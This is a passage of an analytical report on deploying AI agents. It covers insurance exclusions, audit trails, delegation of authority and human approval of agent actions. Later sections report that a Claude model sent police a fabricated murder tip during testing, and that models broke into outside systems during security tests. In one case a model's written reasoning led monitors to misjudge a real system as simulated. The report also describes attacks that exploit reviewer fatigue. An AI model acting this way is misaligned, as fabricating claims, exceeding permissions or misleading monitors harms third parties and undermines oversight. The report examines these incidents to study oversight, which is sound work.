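The exclusions look widespread, judging by regulatory filings. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

But filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option of adding it to a policy. An insurer may file in many states and then use the exclusion only for its riskiest customers, or not at all. AIG, for example, obtained the option and said it had no plans to use it. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Carrier Management that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Before the forms took effect, a founder of Testudo predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately, but Testudo sells separate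 AI cover and benefits if customers believe that prediction.

The approval rates are also hard to compare. CSIS cites a report in The Information that state regulators approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI damages. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that just over 41% were approved in the first months of the year and under 1% were refused. Many of the remaining filings may have been awaiting a decision. Regulators have shown little resistance by either count.

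About 40% of the generative AI exclusions in the Big "I" data were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a company's ordinary cover runs out. A company can therefore be covered for small AI losses but not for the largest ones.

In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026) that most companies have not bought AI-specific insurance policies. Kenneally's company sells risk evidence to insurers, but her claim is plausible for such a new product. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that there had been very few claims so far. Doyle warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". With so few claims, nobody knows yet how courts will interpret the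 exclusions.

### A loss without a hacker

Cyber insurance normally pays after a security event, such as a break-in or an employee's theft of data. An agent can cause the same damage using access that the company deliberately gave it. If an agent exposes customer records while repairing weaknesses in a company's network, there may be no attacker and no unauthorized access.

Insurers began revising their cyber policies to deal with harm caused by AI agents in the summer of 2026, after several AI developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found in August that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their wording, and that insurers were mostly clarifying how cover applies to AI instead of excluding it. QBE said its cyber policies still pay if an AI-related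 event leads to a conventional cyber incident.

That leaves out the most important case for delegation, an agent that works as designed and makes an expensive decision. Some insurers may not treat this as a cyber loss. CSIS notes that a policy that defines a "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover what an agent does. ISO confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions specifically for agentic AI, so the gap in coverage could widen.

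### Cover written for agents

Several companies now sell insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered a performance guarantee that pays if a particular system exceeds an error rate agreed with the customer. Armilla covers errors and underperformance up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company covers up to $50 million.

The terms determine whether such a policy would help the payments firm. Testudo covers third-party claims, including those for financial losses from an AI system's errors, but it does not obviously cover money the firm itself loses to a fraudster. AXA XL's AI extension covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. The insurer's job is easier because it can ask customers how they built and tested the model, but the restriction excludes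 most companies that deploy AI.

*AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that had just raised $10 million. Harbor wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen, and cover the remaining risk with its own money. An insurer that sees every action could learn how often agents fail, information other insurers lack. It would also gain some authority over the agents, and would have an incentive to block too much, because it would pay for disasters but earn nothing when an agent makes a useful payment.

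### A firm that can't afford one bad year

The payments agent in the earlier example earned the firm £500,000 a year after losses from ordinary mistakes. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of a single £20 million loss, and the firm earns £5 million a year. An insurer offers to cover the large loss for £300,000 a year, with the firm paying the first £1 million.

| Agent's net result | Insured | Uninsured |
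|---|---|---|
| Normal year (99%) | £200,000 | £500,000 |
| Year with the large loss (1%) | −£800,000 | −£19,500,000 |
| Average per year | £190,000 | £300,000 |

Insurance lowers the agent's average profit, so a firm that cared only about the average would not buy it. The insurer expects to pay out £190,000 a year (1% of £19 million) and charges £110,000 more for its costs, its profit and the chance that it has underestimated the risk.

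But a £20 million loss would cost this firm four years' profit, and over ten years the chance of at least one such loss is almost 10%. The board may reasonably pay £110,000 a year to avoid that. If insurers exclude the risk, the board can't buy this protection and, fearing ruin, will probably cap what the agent may pay, even though the agent is profitable on average. A company earning £500 million could carry the same risk itself and leave the agent's authority unchanged.

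The cost of the cap depends on which payments could cause the large loss. If only the biggest 1% could, the firm could return those to its staff and give up about £5,000 a year. As long as the staff did not make the same mistake, the firm would then earn about £495,000, far more than with insurance. In that case the exclusion has done no harm, and may have led the firm to take a sensible precaution that it could have postponed if it were insured.

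If a fault could misdirect many small payments at once, the firm has to cap their total. Limiting the agent to 100 payments a day would reduce its annual gain to £50,000. If the worst loss fell in proportion, to £2 million, its expected cost would be £20,000 a year. The firm would be left with £30,000 a year, compared with £190,000 if it could insure the agent at full volume.

### Careful deployers or cancelled projects

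The argument for leaving the loss with the deployer is that the deployer chooses the agent's permissions. PocketOS could have kept its token away from the agent more easily than anyone else, and a payments firm can set a daily limit in an afternoon. Neither would have much reason to take these precautions if someone else paid for the agent's mistakes.

Insurance weakens this incentive. Suppose extra testing costs £50,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of the £20 million loss from 1% to 0.5%. For an uninsured firm, that reduces expected losses by £100,000 a year, so the testing is worth it. The insured firm would pay only £1 million of the loss itself, so it saves just £5,000 a year and won't do the testing unless the insurer requires it or lowers the premium in return. Insurers can't do either well unless they can check how customers use AI, and CSIS acknowledges that they mostly can't.

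Liability also fails to deter a firm that can't pay. A company with £2 million in assets would lose at most £2 million in a £20 million disaster, and its victims would bear the rest. The company might therefore take risks that a richer firm would refuse. Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer would have to pay the victims and would charge a firm more if it could tell that the firm was reckless.

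CSIS argues the opposite, that for many businesses "activities that cannot be insured are effectively prohibited". Companies often refuse to work with suppliers that cannot show they are insured, so even a firm willing to take the risk may lose contracts. CSIS also sees insurers as useful private regulators, since fire insurers helped create and enforce American building codes. Insurers that exclude AI altogether give up the chance to reward firms for testing their agents or limiting the agents' permissions.

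The warning is convincing, but CSIS does not show that exclusions have already stopped many safe uses. CSIS itself says there is general agreement that existing policies cover AI, and its evidence is mostly filings for future renewals. A fair test would check whether similar firms with and without an exclusion gave their agents different permissions.

The cyber insurance market also gives reason to doubt that insurers would be good regulators. In a 2025 study that CSIS discusses, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, imposed shallow security requirements, and may have helped finance criminals by reimbursing ransoms. CSIS replies that those insurers lacked the means to inspect their customers, which is a fair explanation, but AI insurers mostly lack those means too.

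Both sides want better data on incidents. A single firm would need about 300 years without a disaster to be 95% confident that its yearly chance of one is below 1%. An insurer could collect that much experience in a year from 300 firms, though a year without a disaster would be much weaker evidence if the firms all used the same model. CSIS therefore proposes a national database of AI incidents, along with a government backstop for losses too large and too widely shared for private insurers to pay.

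## Records that show who authorized what

When a payment goes wrong, the deployer, its insurer and perhaps a court will want to know whether the AI agent exceeded its authority. A bank statement can't settle that, because it shows only that money left the account, not who authorized the payment. A firm with no better record also has little basis for giving the agent more authority later.

An audit trail for one action needs the agent's identity, the person or rule that authorized it, the limits of that authority, the action, the information the agent relied on, and the result. Many systems log only the action and the result. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci and Lu for an industry group that writes identity standards, points out that an organization may then know that something happened but not whether it was permitted.

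### One payment, written down

Suppose the firm that makes 1,000 supplier payments a day keeps a record like this for each one.

| Part of the record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Payments agent 7, using its own account; model version installed on November 3 |
| Authorized by | Standing rule 12, signed by the head of accounts on October 1, expires on December 31 |
| Limits | Up to £10,000 per payment; approved suppliers only; invoice within £20 of the order; no change to the supplier's bank details in the past 30 days |
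| Action | Paid £8,400 to Harlow Paper at 10:42 on November 16 |
| Information relied on | Invoice, order, delivery note, and the supplier's bank details as they stood at 10:41 |
| Result | Bank accepted the payment at 10:43; supplier confirmed receipt on November 18 |

If the money had gone to a fraudster instead, this record would help the firm find the cause. If someone had changed the bank details a week earlier, the agent would have broken its limits and the payments system would have failed to stop it. If the limits had not mentioned bank details, the fault would lie with the head of accounts, who signed the rule. The model version matters too, because a run of bad payments that began on November 3 would point to the vendor's new model.

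Now suppose the agent uses a clerk's login because that was quicker than creating its own account. The agent's payments are recorded under the clerk's name, so the firm can no longer tell which payments the clerk made, and either could be blamed for the other's mistakes. The agent can also do whatever the clerk can, which may include adding new suppliers, and the firm can't lock it out without locking out the clerk.

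A service account, which belongs to software instead of a person, is only a partial improvement if several agents share it. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly on delegation between agents notes that all their actions then look the same in the logs. An agent that an employee runs without approval may leave the firm with no record.

### A payer, a bookkeeping agent and a banking agent

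Least privilege is an old rule in computer security that gives each person or program only the access its task requires. O'Reilly's article applies the rule to an example in which a payer asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment. The bookkeeping agent passes the request to a banking agent, which transfers the money. Only the banking agent needs access to the bank.

Authority should also shrink at each handover. Suppose a manager may approve payments of up to £50,000 to any approved supplier. The manager lets the bookkeeping agent request payment of this month's invoices from Harlow Paper, up to £10,000 in total. The bookkeeping agent then sends the banking agent a request, valid for ten minutes, for a single payment of £8,400 to the account on file. If the bookkeeping agent accepts a fake invoice, it can request at most £10,000, and only for Harlow Paper, whereas with the manager's login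 it could have requested up to £50,000 for any approved supplier.

Authority shrinks along the chain even though only the last agent can move money, because that banking agent may use its bank credentials only for a request that someone has authorized.

The banking agent should check more than whether a request came from an authorized bookkeeper, which is all the article suggests it needs to know. A bookkeeping agent that has fallen for a fake invoice is still authorized, so the banking agent should also receive the manager's limits and refuse anything outside them. Bucci and Lu's rule of granting the minimum permissions the purpose requires works better than the article's demand that each agent get strictly fewer permissions than the one before. The article's rule is too rigid because an agent sometimes has good reason to pass on a whole task.

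Bucci and Lu also want systems to check authority at the moment an agent acts, because the manager may have withdrawn it since the agent logged in. If the system can't complete the check, it should refuse the action. A two-hour failure of the checking system in an eight-hour day would delay about 250 of the firm's payments, but for most suppliers a late payment is much easier to correct than an unauthorized one.

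### Why chains of agents lose track

Two widely used protocols, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, let agents connect to tools and to one another. Access often depends on a token, a digital pass that a program receives when a user clicks "Allow". The agent holding the token may hand part of its task to a second agent. According to O'Reilly's article, the second agent may then reuse the token, which usually permits too much, or work without one, which leaves no trace of the delegation.

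For example, an agent with permission to read quarterly revenue might pass the figures to a charting agent, which sends them to an outside service that draws the chart. Each agent stays within what it takes to be its task, but together they have sent the figures outside the company without any person's approval.

One proposed solution is a short-lived token that carries the agent's identity, its narrowed permissions and a record of every handover. The article was written by someone who is developing such a protocol and so has an interest in the diagnosis, but who concedes that no such approach has reached mainstream use.

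Better tokens would not settle whether the person who issued a permission had the right to. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly granted the authority. For example, a clerk who may approve only up to £1,000 could issue an agent a £10,000 permission if the software let them. The paper proposes a public registry that ties every agent to a legal person, with software that checks the relevant legal terms before each action. That might help when agents from different companies deal with one another. Within one firm, it would be much cheaper to make the software reject any permission that exceeds the issuer's own limit in the scheme of delegation.

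The scheme may be wrong about who decides. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) proposes measuring the gap between formal and real authority, partly by comparing an organization's documents with logs of its decisions. Shariff has not yet tested the method. But where such a gap exists, an agent that follows the written rules will behave differently from the staff it replaces.

Nobody has good figures on how many organizations could reconstruct a chain of delegation. O'Reilly's article asserts that most teams have not written down which agents call which others, but gives no data. Surveys by companies that sell monitoring tools are weak evidence, because the companies benefit from alarming answers and respondents report what they believe their systems can trace. A firm can test itself more reliably by picking 20 past payments at random and asking someone from another department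 to work out, from the records alone, who authorized each one.

### Financial controls and separation of duties

Since 1977, securities law has required companies listed in the United States to keep accurate books and maintain controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must examine those controls too.

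Because authorization can be "general," management doesn't have to approve every payment an AI agent makes. A standing rule like the one in the sample record can cover thousands of payments, provided the company can show that they stayed within it. If nobody wrote down the agent's authority, the company would struggle to satisfy an auditor even if every payment had been correct.

Auditors also look for separation of duties, meaning no single person can add a supplier, approve its invoice and release the money. A firm that gives all three tasks to one agent removes this separation. Dividing them among three agents restores it formally, but perhaps not in practice. If two independent checkers each miss one fake invoice in 20, only one in 400 will get past both. But two copies of one model with the same instructions may miss the same invoices, so one in 20 would still get through.

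An administrator who can change all three agents' permissions poses a similar problem, because that person can in effect do all three jobs. The firm therefore needs a record of permission changes as well as payments, and the administrator should not be able to edit it.

### Europe's logging duty and the security agencies' advice

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan, to log events automatically. Vendors and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. For most of these uses, the EU has postponed the start from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, the start moved from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028.

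The duty does not apply to an agent that only pays suppliers, since the Act does not class that use as high-risk. The Act is also vague about what a log must contain, listing minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces on camera footage. Those logs must identify the people who verified a match. A company could probably comply by keeping a log that shows which applicants its hiring agent rejected but not who authorized the agent to reject them.

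In May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners, including agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, published guidance that comes closer to the sample record. They recommend giving each agent its own verified identity, short-lived credentials and only the access it needs, having a person approve high-impact actions, and starting with low-risk tasks. The guidance is voluntary, so its influence will depend on whether buyers, auditors and insurers adopt it as their standard.

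The technical standards are less settled. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how organizations could identify agents, control what they may do and trace their actions back to a person. NIST asked industry for comments on a possible demonstration project and imposed no requirements. A company that wants to give its agents proper identities today has to adapt methods designed for people and ordinary software.

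### What US agencies need not keep

US government agencies do not have to keep all the material they generate with AI. They may destroy federal records only under an approved schedule, but the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) says that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Whether the material is a federal record depends on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it for a decision, circulating it or using it for official business.

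Agencies have good reason not to keep a record of all AI use, because preserving every question users type would produce an enormous archive of almost no value. An official put the number of users of the government's AI deals at over 3.4 million in May (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). If an employee asks a chatbot about possible topics for a paper and then drops the idea, nobody will need the answer later.

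The National Archives lists five common uses of AI: research questions, summaries, first drafts, meeting notes and revisions. None involves an agent that pays, files or deletes anything. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions and essential transactions, so a payment or a refused benefit would need a record whether a person or an agent made the decision. The log of how an agent reached that result has less protection, because an audit trail is not a federal record merely because an agency keeps it. It becomes one if, for example, the agency captures it for an investigation.

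An investigator needs an AI agent's log from before anyone suspected a problem, but the agency may have lawfully deleted it by the time the investigation starts. Agencies can avoid this because each one decides which records its business needs require it to keep. The National Archives gives the example of an agency that has staff save the prompts they used to search for documents requested under freedom-of-information law, in case the agency later has to justify the search. An agency could also require a saved record of every action an AI agent takes in its name.

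### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, an AI agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set its Claude Haiku 4.5 model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page had a form for information about the case, and the model filled it in and submitted it.

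The police and Anthropic both had a record of the tip. It was in the police website's records, but it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to officers. Anthropic found it in its own test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip. By those dates, 72 days passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip in the logs, and another nine before the company reported it.

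In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic judged that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable". Both positions are reasonable. The spam filter kept the tip from wasting detectives' time, but Anthropic had no part in that, and a more convincing tip could have sent them after an innocent person.

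A program that compared each action with the agent's limits might not have flagged the tip. The model's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but, as Anthropic acknowledged, they "did not rule out form submissions". But the model wrote in the tip that it remembered someone "matching the description", and the page it relied on contained no description of a suspect. A reader with both the page and the tip could have seen at once that the model had made up the claim.

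Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The company had kept the logs, but it took this authority away from its agents because it could not be confident of noticing misuse.

Logs on this scale are very hard to review. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems. It later found that the search had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained another break-in. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first automated pass selected 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 153,000 hours, or roughly 90 working years.

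### Whether to believe an agent's reasons

Many AI agents write out their reasoning as they work, but Anthropic's investigation of the break-ins gives strong reason for caution about recording that text as the explanation for each action. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, so the company first concluded that they had attacked real systems because they believed this. It later decided that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

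Anthropic had tested the explanation by altering the evidence and rerunning one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through the incident. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it acted much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The belief it had written down therefore predicted its actions poorly.

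The written reasoning can also mislead an automated reviewer. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognize a real system when they saw the results of its actions one at a time, without the earlier context.

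That suggests a firm should save what the agent saw and did, and have at least one reviewer judge the action from that evidence before reading the agent's explanation. The explanation is still worth keeping. In another of the break-ins, a model correctly wrote that its target was a real company and then assumed that the exercise allowed the attack, which showed investigators where its judgement had failed.

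### The price of keeping records and the price of reading them

Storage is cheap. If each of the firm's 250,000 payments a year generated a megabyte of records, including the documents, a year's records would take up 250 gigabytes. Storing them at 2 pence per gigabyte a month would cost £60 a year. Setting up the logging would cost much more, especially across several vendors' systems, but most of that would be a one-time cost.

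The main expense is paying people to read the records. Suppose an employee who costs £30 an hour needs five minutes per record. Reading them all would cost £625,000 a year, which is more than the £500,000 the agent earns for the firm. Reading a random sample of ten a day would cost only £6,250 a year, but if one payment in 1,000 were harmful, the sample would include a harmful one only about every 100 working days. The sample is more useful for spotting a sudden deterioration. If the rate of harmful payments rose tenfold, the reader would see one about every ten working days.

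Software can check every record against the agent's limits and pass the unusual ones to a person. Suppose it flags 20 payments a day, which cost £12,500 a year to read, and these include 80% of the harmful payments, or 200 a year. If reading them on the same day let the firm recover one in ten of those 200, it would save £200,000 a year. As the Philadelphia tip shows, the firm should also keep the random sample, because the software can only check for problems that someone has thought of.

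The privacy objection is harder to answer. A complete record of what an agent read creates a second copy of any personal data, which more people may see and a thief may find. It can also become a record of the employees who work with the agent. One National Archives example is an agency that uses the audit trail of an employee's AI use to investigate that employee. Staff who expect this may avoid the approved agent or give it less information than it needs.

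European data protection law requires organizations to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. A firm can still have a good audit trail if it keeps some parts longer than others. It could keep the authorization, the limits and the amount paid for years, since these contain little personal data, and delete the documents and conversations after a few months unless someone has disputed the payment. It could also store a reference to the original invoice and a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes, instead of a second copy. But some frauds may surface only after the documents are gone, and a fingerprint can't show what a deleted invoice contained.

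## Approval chains and what reviewers catch

An audit trail can show that a manager approved a payment at 10:42, but not whether the manager read the invoice first. The protection an approval gives depends on how often the approver would notice and stop a bad action.

### One request, from trigger to decision

Organizations set rules for which actions need approval. The firm that makes 1,000 supplier payments a day might require approval for every payment or only for those to a new bank account. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can act without approval inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, but has to request approval for anything that reaches outside it.

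*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that the major agent platforms have arrived at similar designs. The agent pauses before a consequential action, shows the reviewer structured information, and continues only after an explicit decision, which the system records. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also let the reviewer edit the action's details, so a clerk who spots a wrong amount could correct it instead of refusing the payment.

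Reviewers may not see enough to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). Prompts typically show a command but not its effect on files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

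*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the relevant facts may also lie outside the action. A clerk who sees a request to pay Harlow Paper £8,400 can't tell from the request that the agent changed Harlow's bank details an hour earlier.

The clerk also has incentives to approve, even when not tired. Approving takes one click, but a clerk who refuses has to explain why, and somebody has to investigate while the supplier waits for its money. The clerk will probably hear about a mistaken refusal the same day, while a bad payment may go unnoticed for weeks. The clerk can then point out that the agent proposed it.

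### Five reviewers, or 25 seconds each

A reviewer who spends two minutes on each request can clear 210 in a seven-hour day, so the firm needs five reviewers for its 1,000 daily payments. A single reviewer would have about 25 seconds for each payment, which is barely enough time to open the invoice.

Even five reviewers would have little slack. If requests arrive at random and some take longer to review than others, the average time from request to decision is

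1/(μ − λ),

where μ (mu) is the number of requests one reviewer can clear in a day and λ (lambda) is the number that arrive. The answer is in working days of 420 minutes. With 200 requests a day, it is 1/(210 − 200), or a tenth of a day, which is 42 minutes.

| Requests per day for one reviewer | Share of capacity in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 71% | 7 minutes |
| 190 | 90% | 21 minutes |
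| 200 | 95% | 42 minutes |
| 205 | 98% | 84 minutes |
| 209 | 99.5% | 7 hours |

Increasing the load from 200 to 205 requests a day doubles the delay. A reviewer who is idle at 9:30 can't save that time for a rush at 11:00, and one who is nearly always busy takes a long time to clear a backlog. The formula gives a long-run average, so the delay on a single day could be much shorter or longer.

The firm can reduce the delay without hiring anyone. If all five reviewers take requests from one shared queue instead of getting 200 each, the average time to a decision falls from 42 minutes to about nine, because no request waits behind a slow one while another reviewer is idle. Adding a second, equally busy approver to the chain would instead raise the average from 42 minutes to 84.

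Skimming also shortens the queue. If a reviewer with 205 requests a day cuts each review from two minutes to one minute and 45 seconds, the average delay falls from 84 minutes to 12. Suppliers and colleagues would notice the faster approvals immediately, but it might be months before anyone noticed that the reviewer had stopped opening the delivery notes.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays for itself if

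chance of harm × chance of catching it × loss > cost of the check.

The value of a check, like the value of a veto in Aghion and Tirole's model, is a product of several factors, so one small factor can make it small. In the payment example, one payment in 1,000 is harmful and costs £10,000, so a perfect check would be worth £10 per payment. If the reviewer costs £45 an hour, a two-minute check costs £1.50, and the reviewer has to catch at least 15% of harmful payments to be worth employing. The real threshold is somewhat higher because reviewers also delay good payments and sometimes refuse them.

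Some actions within an organization can be much more likely to cause harm than others. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority studied technology changes at financial firms in 2019 and found that 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of major ones, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. If reviewers were equally good at spotting problems in both groups and each incident caused the same loss, checking a major change would be worth more than twice as much as checking an average one.

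### One dangerous command in each session

The chance of catching a harmful action is the hardest of these factors to measure, since nobody counts the harmful requests that reviewers miss. One solution is to plant some. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

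Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode, an automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default for many customers, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

In the payment example, a check by a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful payments is worth £1.36, slightly less than the £1.50 it costs. A check that catches 89% is worth £8.90. If payment clerks tired as the testers did, each check would be worth £1.70 early in the day but £0.50 after 50 requests. A clerk with 200 requests a day would handle three-quarters of them after that point.

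Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have made almost no difference, because they refused only six commands that auto mode allowed. In the payment example, a human check that added so little would be worth about 6 pence.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command and may have read less carefully than a developer whose own database was at risk. Refusals may also have fallen over a session partly because people who click through quickly see more prompts, and so were more likely to reach 50. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the timing of the dangerous command at random.

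The 13.6% figure is therefore weak evidence of how a particular accounts department would perform. But real users would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match auto mode.

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many click reflexively. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users' rejection of 39% of the plans Claude presents is more revealing, because it shows that they push back when they have something to disagree with. But users may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the 39% does not measure how many dangers they catch.

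The company's third comparison used sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

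Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The safety systems may also have flagged sessions in which auto mode had blocked something, and those harmless sessions would lower auto mode's percentage. The result fits the experiment but adds only modest support.

### Fewer prompts and a higher catch rate

People can do much better than 13.6%. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an independent experiment in which 113 Americans who did not work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overstepped, and took about eight seconds per decision.

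Yan's participants saw only 18 requests and should have refused more than a third of them, so they had frequent reminders to pay attention. The prompts also described each action in plain language. But the two catch rates measure different things, since Yan's improper actions were often mild and sometimes helpful. For example, of the 34 people who reviewed every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

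The payments firm's prompts are as simple as Yan's, but bad requests are far rarer and its reviewers work for much longer each day than Yan's participants did. The reviewers could easily do worse than those participants. A catch rate of 59.6% would make each check worth £5.96, so the firm would need to measure its own rate before deciding whether to keep the reviewers.

In a second group, a model screened the actions first. It allowed eight and sent the other ten, including all seven improper ones, to the participants. They still approved 46% of the improper actions. Screening saves reviewers time, but it can't prevent harm if they approve the improper actions it sends them.

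A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each rule, they chose whether the assistant could always act, had to ask first or could never act. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules but blocked only about 40% of the improper actions. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 improper actions that went ahead. People in all three groups reported a high degree of control, so a manager's confidence in an approval process is poor evidence that it works.

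### How approval fatigue sets in

Approval fatigue is older than AI agents. Research from the early 2010s found that few people read or understood the permission screens when installing an app, and that people tended to accept consent notices that looked like boilerplate. People who approve many harmless requests learn that reading them is usually a waste of time.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed others about how they handle agents' requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and said this defeated the purpose of using a faster tool.

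These answers are self-reported, and few people like to admit carelessness, but they do show where people think their attention goes. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. That is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it fails when a dangerous request looks routine.

Attackers can also exploit reviewers' fatigue. The Singapore document cites work by Google DeepMind on possible attacks that would wear reviewers down with requests or show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. For example, a fraudster who knows that a clerk stops reading invoices in the afternoon can send a fake one then.

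### Code reviewers over seven months

Records of real reviews can show whether the same people become less careful over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025, by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agents submit their code as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back.

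| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Typical time until the review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

The approval and waiting figures compare the first and second halves of each person's reviews, while the other rows compare the first tenth with the last. About half of the reviewers became more likely to approve, and 28% became less likely.

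Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents deserve more trust, given in to a growing backlog, or approved out of habit. Yu and colleagues favour habit, mainly because the people whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because reviewers mostly comment on things they want changed, so anyone who sees better code will approve more and comment less.

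In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' changes and 37.8% of human programmers' changes in the same projects. By June, the human rate had fallen to 29.1%, while the agents' rate had risen, and it reached 41.7% in July. Reviewers are therefore unlikely to have simply become more lenient with everyone, but the comparison doesn't rule out that the agents improved. They probably did, since all four of the main agents in the study received updates that year.

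The study found that agents' changes became easier to approve and that reviewers wrote less about them. It did not measure code quality, so it cannot show that reviewers let more bugs through. The longer waits suggest that some reviewers were close to capacity, where a little more work causes much longer delays, though they may also have put routine changes aside on purpose.

### Change boards and human oversight before AI agents

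Technology departments have long required approval for changes to live systems, often from a change advisory board, a committee outside the team that wrote the change. DORA, a research programme on how organizations deliver software, summarizes its 2019 research in *Streamlining change approval*. External approval slowed delivery, and DORA found no evidence that a more formal process was associated with fewer failed changes. It suggests that slow approval leads teams to release their work in larger batches, which are riskier.

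DORA's finding is a correlation, and companies with fragile systems may be more likely to set up boards. But the FCA also doubted the boards' value. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that boards approved more than 90% of the major changes the regulator examined, and that some boards had never rejected one. Since more than 96% of major changes caused no incident, approval was usually correct. A board that never rejects a change is harder to defend as a safeguard, though it may still be useful for coordination. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*, the FCA suggested that boards might work more like flight control.

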